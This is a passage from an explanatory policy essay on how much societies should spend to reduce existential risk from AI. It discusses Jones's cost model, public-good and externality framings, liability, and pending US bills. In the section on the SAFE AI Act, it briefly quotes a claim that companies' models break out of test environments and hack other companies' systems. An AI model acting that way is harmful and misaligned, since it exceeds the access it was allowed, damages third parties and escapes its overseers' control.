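Shulman and Thornley also think that appeals to future generations can backfire. "Longtermists", who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, are best known for arguing that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many people reject this premise. For those who accept it, Shulman and Thornley say, the argument "overshoots" because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from the living for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would remove a government that cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Shulman and Thornley object for the same reason to Matheny's comparison of undiscounted future lives with the prices governments pay to save present ones.

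The faster extra spending stops helping, the less the argument overshoots. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives are about 1.25 million times the number of people alive today. Multiplying the stake in the worked example by that factor raises the best level of spending from $2.3 trillion to about $16 trillion, a sevenfold increase. Under Parson's formula, with *a* equal to 1, the best level of spending grows with the square root of the stake, so it would rise more than a thousandfold, to a level no democracy would pay.

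Ord disagreed that longtermists must ask for too much. He argued that believing people matter equally whenever they live does not require unlimited sacrifice, just as believing they matter equally wherever they live does not. A moral theory can limit what governments may demand of their citizens. Many people also have reasons to dread extinction that do not depend on adding up future lives, such as not wanting to be the generation that ends a line of 10,000 others. His own suggestion of eventually spending 1 per cent of world output is hardly extreme.

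Thornley answered that the chapter was aimed only at the best-known argument. He said the other arguments may not overshoot, but a government cannot use them to work out how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. That is a fair objection to setting a budget with them, but not to using them to persuade voters, which Shulman and Thornley recommend. They cite a survey in which the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23 to 50 per cent when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

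They expect a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because both would start with the best measures, and each measure makes the next less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, so that the total risk is 1 per cent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

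### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. A representative person has income *y*, consumes *c* and spends *x* on reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise

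*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The best choice satisfies the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*.

The left side is what the person gives up by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the extra chance of survival that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges this into a rule of thumb that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent), times the risk, times the value of life. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1 per cent risk and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the ratio is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

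In his baseline, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1 per cent risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. That annual spending is about a hundred times the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's package. They priced a list of specific measures, whereas Jones assumes that more spending would always reduce the risk further.

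He then adds one future generation the size of today's population. Each of its members counts for twice as much as a typical living American, because that American is about 40 and has already lived part of a lifetime. The best level of spending rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP, and the risk falls to 0.56 per cent. The extra spending removes only 0.11 percentage points of risk, a third of what the original 15.8 per cent removed.

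Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, such as zero to 2 per cent for the risk. With no weight on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in 33.1 per cent of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Counting one future generation raised the average to 18.4 per cent and cut the share of simulations in which it was best to spend nothing to 15.0 per cent. In nearly a fifth of the simulations, then, spending was worthwhile only when the future generation was counted. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, and there is little evidence about how much risk a dollar of AI safety spending removes.

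The model contains no free-riding. The risk depends on what everybody spends, and when the representative person spends more, so does everybody else. Jones's figures are therefore what a perfectly coordinated public would spend. In reality, one person acting alone who gave up 15.8 per cent of their income would hardly change the risk.

Suppose the public in the model were divided into equal groups, each of which counted only its own members' lives. With Jones's baseline numbers, two groups would together spend 8.3 per cent of GDP, compared with 15.8 per cent for an undivided public, and five groups would spend nothing.

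### How much of today's shortfall is generational

Shulman and Thornley quote Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion, or 6,000 times the higher figure. Spending has since grown, but not nearly that much. If Jones's inputs are even roughly right, people now alive would gain from spending far more, so the present level is too low even without counting future generations.

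Free-riding between countries explains part of the gap, especially for countries the size of Britain. As with asteroids, it cannot explain why the United States turns down measures whose cost would be justified by the American lives saved alone. Like Posner, Shulman and Thornley blame the difficulty of taking such dangers seriously, but they also blame free-riding among citizens. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer country, but hardly anyone has an interest in campaigning for one, because a campaigner bears much of the burden and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Without public demand, politicians have little reason to act.

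The generational step becomes important once the living have bought all the safety they want for themselves. In the worked example, it accounts for the whole increase from $2.3 trillion to $4.6 trillion. It matters sooner for measures that do little for the living, such as refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. In a catastrophe, almost everyone who paid for a refuge would die outside it, so they have little self-interested reason to build one. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for the future. An average of $5 per American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think would be enough to build extensive refuges.

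## Which parts of AI safety are public goods, and what follows for policy

Few people would pay for a refuge that saves only strangers, but plenty of companies already pay for safer AI. A bank that answers customers' questions with a chatbot wants one that does not invent interest rates, and it will pay more for it. The developer collects the extra money, so this kind of reliability is largely a private good, like good brakes on a car. Other parts of AI safety benefit people who never deal with the developer:

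| Part of AI safety | Who gains | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability that customers notice | The customer and the developer | The developer |
| Protection of outsiders, such as a company that a model might hack | People who have no contract with the developer | The developer, if victims can sue it |
| Published safety research | Every developer, and the public through them | Governments and charities, and companies in part |
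| A lower risk of global catastrophe | Everyone, including future generations | Large countries, up to their own share |
| Restraint in building dangerous systems | Everyone, if nobody defects | Each state, if it trusts the others |

Research becomes a public good only when somebody publishes it. A company that finds a better way to detect deception in its models can keep the method secret, and only its own users benefit. Once the company publishes the method, rivals can use it without paying.

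A lower risk of global catastrophe is a public good whatever an AI developer does. A developer that stops its model from helping someone start a pandemic protects its competitors' employees and their descendants as much as its own.

### What companies leave out

Developers supplied a good deal of safety before any law required it. They test new models before release and publish the results in documents called system cards, partly because they lose customers when their models fail publicly. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a campaign group, and more than a dozen other organisations acknowledged this progress in a letter to Senate leaders, but they pointed out that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

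AI companies seem to have neglected preparing for extreme risks from future systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on this preparation in the summer of 2025. Anthropic got a D, Google DeepMind got a D minus, and the other five got an F. The institute campaigns on AI risk and set the standard itself, and the companies may have improved since. Still, the low grades fit the theory, which predicts that companies will put the least effort into preparing for extreme risks because customers have little reason to pay extra for it.

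Andrew Leigh's Australian Treasury lecture gives a reason to expect neglect besides the failures across borders and generations. He writes the probability of extinction as *p*(*A*, *D*), where *A* is the stock of dangerous capability and *D* is the stock of defensive capacity. In AI, *A* includes more autonomous models and faster AI-assisted research, while *D* includes monitoring, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and institutions willing to delay a release. A company that adds to *A* earns profits or a strategic advantage, but much of the gain from adding to *D* goes to its rivals and to future generations, so the market produces too much *A* and too little *D*.

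If Leigh is right, more money for safety would solve only half the problem, because companies would still have too strong an incentive to build dangerous capability. The problem could also arise inside a single country with no foreign rivals. But Leigh does not measure either stock, and companies do profit from some kinds of defence, since a business will not give an AI agent access to its bank account unless it trusts the agent. His argument is more convincing for defences that customers do not notice.

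The available figures for AI safety spending and total AI investment are not directly comparable, so they cannot show exactly how lopsided the mix is. Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020 covers only work on existential risk from AI. Stanford University's AI Index put worldwide corporate investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, a total that includes mergers and share offerings but not what companies spend out of their own revenue. The second figure is at least 5,000 times the first, but safety spending grew in the four years between them, so the true ratio was probably much smaller. Company accounts would not give a precise ratio either, because the same work can make a model both safer and easier to sell.

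### The good and the tools that produce it

In a 2025 paper for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Blomquist and colleagues distinguish a world in which AI systems are safe, which is a public good, from the tools that produce it, much as clean air is a public good while the filter on a factory chimney is a private one. The tools include computing power and skilled researchers, which are rival, and testing methods, which a company can protect with patents or trade secrets. Governments can therefore treat safety as a public good without making every safety tool free.

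International statements have not always distinguished the knowledge and methods used to make AI safe from the resulting safety. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice issued a statement that was an early use of the public-good framing. According to Blomquist and colleagues, it treated safety protocols and verification methods as public goods themselves. The Manhattan Declaration, from the same month, treated scientific knowledge about AI as a public good. But a published protocol makes the world safer only if developers follow it.

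Some tools also make AI more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Better interpretability, meaning a better understanding of what happens inside a model, can help a developer notice dangerous behaviour and can also help it build a stronger model. In Leigh's notation, research that adds Δ*D* to defence and Δ*A* to capability reduces the risk only if

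|∂*p*/∂*D*| × Δ*D* > ∂*p*/∂*A* × Δ*A*.

Suppose that each unit of defence lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and each unit of capability raises it by 0.3. A project that adds two units of defence and one of capability then raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points, even if everyone involved thinks of it as safety research. Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to do this calculation for a real project. But some work is clearly safe, such as developing shutdown mechanisms and plans for responding to accidents. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that developers could share more sensitive findings through trusted intermediaries, or publish the principles and withhold the technical details.

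Their third concern is political. People now commonly hold the leading developers and a few powerful states responsible for AI safety. Calling it a global public good could spread that responsibility so widely that nobody in particular has to act. The label could also make poorer countries suspect they will have to limit their own use of AI because of risks that originate elsewhere.

### Who should bear the cost

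A handful of companies create much of the danger from advanced AI, whereas no one is to blame for an asteroid and the only question is how to share the cost of deflecting it. This suggests a rival to the public-goods framing, in which the companies impose an externality on everyone else and should pay for it themselves. One stated purpose of the Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill for US states is to place the cost of catastrophic AI harm on "the parties whose activity creates the risk". LawAI, a legal research institute, made a similar argument about a Californian bill in 2024, writing that "all strict liability does is make AI developers pay for the harm they cause".

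The two framings can support the same safety measures but lead to different results, because who pays affects which systems companies build. Suppose a new AI system is worth $1 billion in total but imposes an expected $3 billion of harm on outsiders. Safety work costing $0.5 billion would cut that harm to $1 billion. If the public pays for the safety work, the company builds the system, and society loses $0.5 billion overall. If the company has to pay for both the safety work and the remaining harm, it would owe $1.5 billion, so it does not build the system.

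Treating AI harm as an externality can also deter too much. If the same system were worth $4 billion, of which the company could collect only $1 billion, society would gain $2.5 billion after subtracting the harm, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would still abandon the system. Blomquist and colleagues mention a compromise from climate negotiations, "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives every country obligations but not equal ones. Applied to AI, it would put most of the cost on the leading developers and their governments without excusing anyone else.

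### Liability and its limits

Liability is the most direct way to make developers pay for the harm they cause. An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of court judgments and costly settlements can push AI companies towards safer practices. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 billion of damage to outsiders, and $100 million of extra testing would halve that chance. The testing would reduce the expected damage to outsiders by $250 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage will do the testing, but one that nobody can sue has much less reason to.

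Negligence law normally requires victims to show that the developer was careless, which is hard when even the developer cannot fully explain what its model did. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would let victims take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely analogous to a crime. The Future of Life Institute's bill goes further and would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would pay even if they had been careful. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill exempts businesses that only use or distribute the models.

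Even strict liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. If the developer in the example is worth only $10 billion, the extra testing saves it just $50 million in expected damages, so it will not spend the $100 million. As a partial remedy, LawAI suggests that developers should also face consequences for smaller harms that show a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Suppose the same model has a 20 per cent chance of causing a minor accident, and the testing would halve that chance too. A $2 billion penalty for a minor accident would then add $200 million to the value of testing for the developer, bringing it back to the full $250 million.

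This works only if minor accidents come first and have the same causes as major ones. It also fails for existential risks. With $1,000 trillion at stake, as in the earlier example, the penalty for a minor accident would have to be about $50 trillion, and no one could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ramakrishnan likewise concludes that no change in the rules can fully remove the limits of liability as a way of governing AI.

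Licensing avoids this difficulty because a regulator can refuse permission before any harm occurs. But a national regulator may count only its own citizens' lives, and so demand less caution than the rest of the world would want.

### The proposals in Congress

American legislators have proposed both remedies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on advanced AI that were before Congress in early December. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

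The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican released as a discussion draft on 2 December, contains the clearest attempt to deal with the externality. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whom customer contracts don't cover. Such harm already occurs. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, quotes her as saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The CLAIM Act, a separate draft from Representative Lori Trahan, deals only with liability and would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out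 AI liability proposal*.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is a true licensing scheme, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models, which could weaken them if developers are allowed to choose a lenient tester.

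All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could still adopt strict liability. As recently as September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's greatest weakness is delay. The government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force.

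### Paying for shared research

Liability and licensing give a developer reasons to make its own models safe, but not to help its rivals do the same. Public funding can fill that gap if recipients must publish whatever is safe to publish. Governments should expect to pay companies for research that governments want shared. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may do less of this research if they must pay for it themselves and then give the results away.

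A joint international project would spread the cost across countries. It would suit problems that one breakthrough could solve for everyone, such as how to prove reliably that a system will behave as intended. Leigh points to the international network of AI safety institutes, which has begun to collaborate on research and testing. Its ten members include Australia, Kenya, the European Union and the United States. He suggests that a country of Australia's size should specialise in one area, such as cyber security or evaluation. A larger project would need rules about secrecy from the start, because some of its discoveries would also help members build more powerful systems.

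A tax on advanced AI chips could pay for this research. Chips are physical goods that only a few firms can make, so governments could collect the tax at the factory or the border. For example, a 1 per cent tax on $300 billion of yearly sales would raise $3 billion, or 60 times the upper end of Ord's estimate for 2020. Even that would be far below the 1 per cent of GDP a year that Jones finds worthwhile in most of his scenarios. The tax would also fall most heavily on the developers who use the most computing power, in line with the externality framing. But a hospital and a reckless laboratory would pay the same tax on the same chip, so the tax should fund research alongside liability and licensing, not replace them.

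### Restraint that others can check

Paying a state to restrain its AI development will not work if it expects its rivals to carry on. The countries with leading developers would have to agree on limits and be able to check each other's compliance. Large data centres and chip shipments are easier to inspect than secret software improvements, so an agreement would probably start with limits on computing power. Such an agreement would become less reliable as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

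Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. The agency could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would not bind laboratories in other countries, but they might help to secure an international agreement, because a government that can verify limits on its own companies can credibly offer those limits in exchange for limits elsewhere.

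Bostrom has warned that badly designed precaution can increase existential risk. A permanent halt to technological progress could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity might never develop what it needs to flourish. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. Blomquist and colleagues fear that a strict licensing law in one country could have the opposite effect if developers moved somewhere with weaker rules. The law would then slow the most careful companies while the least careful developed the most advanced systems.
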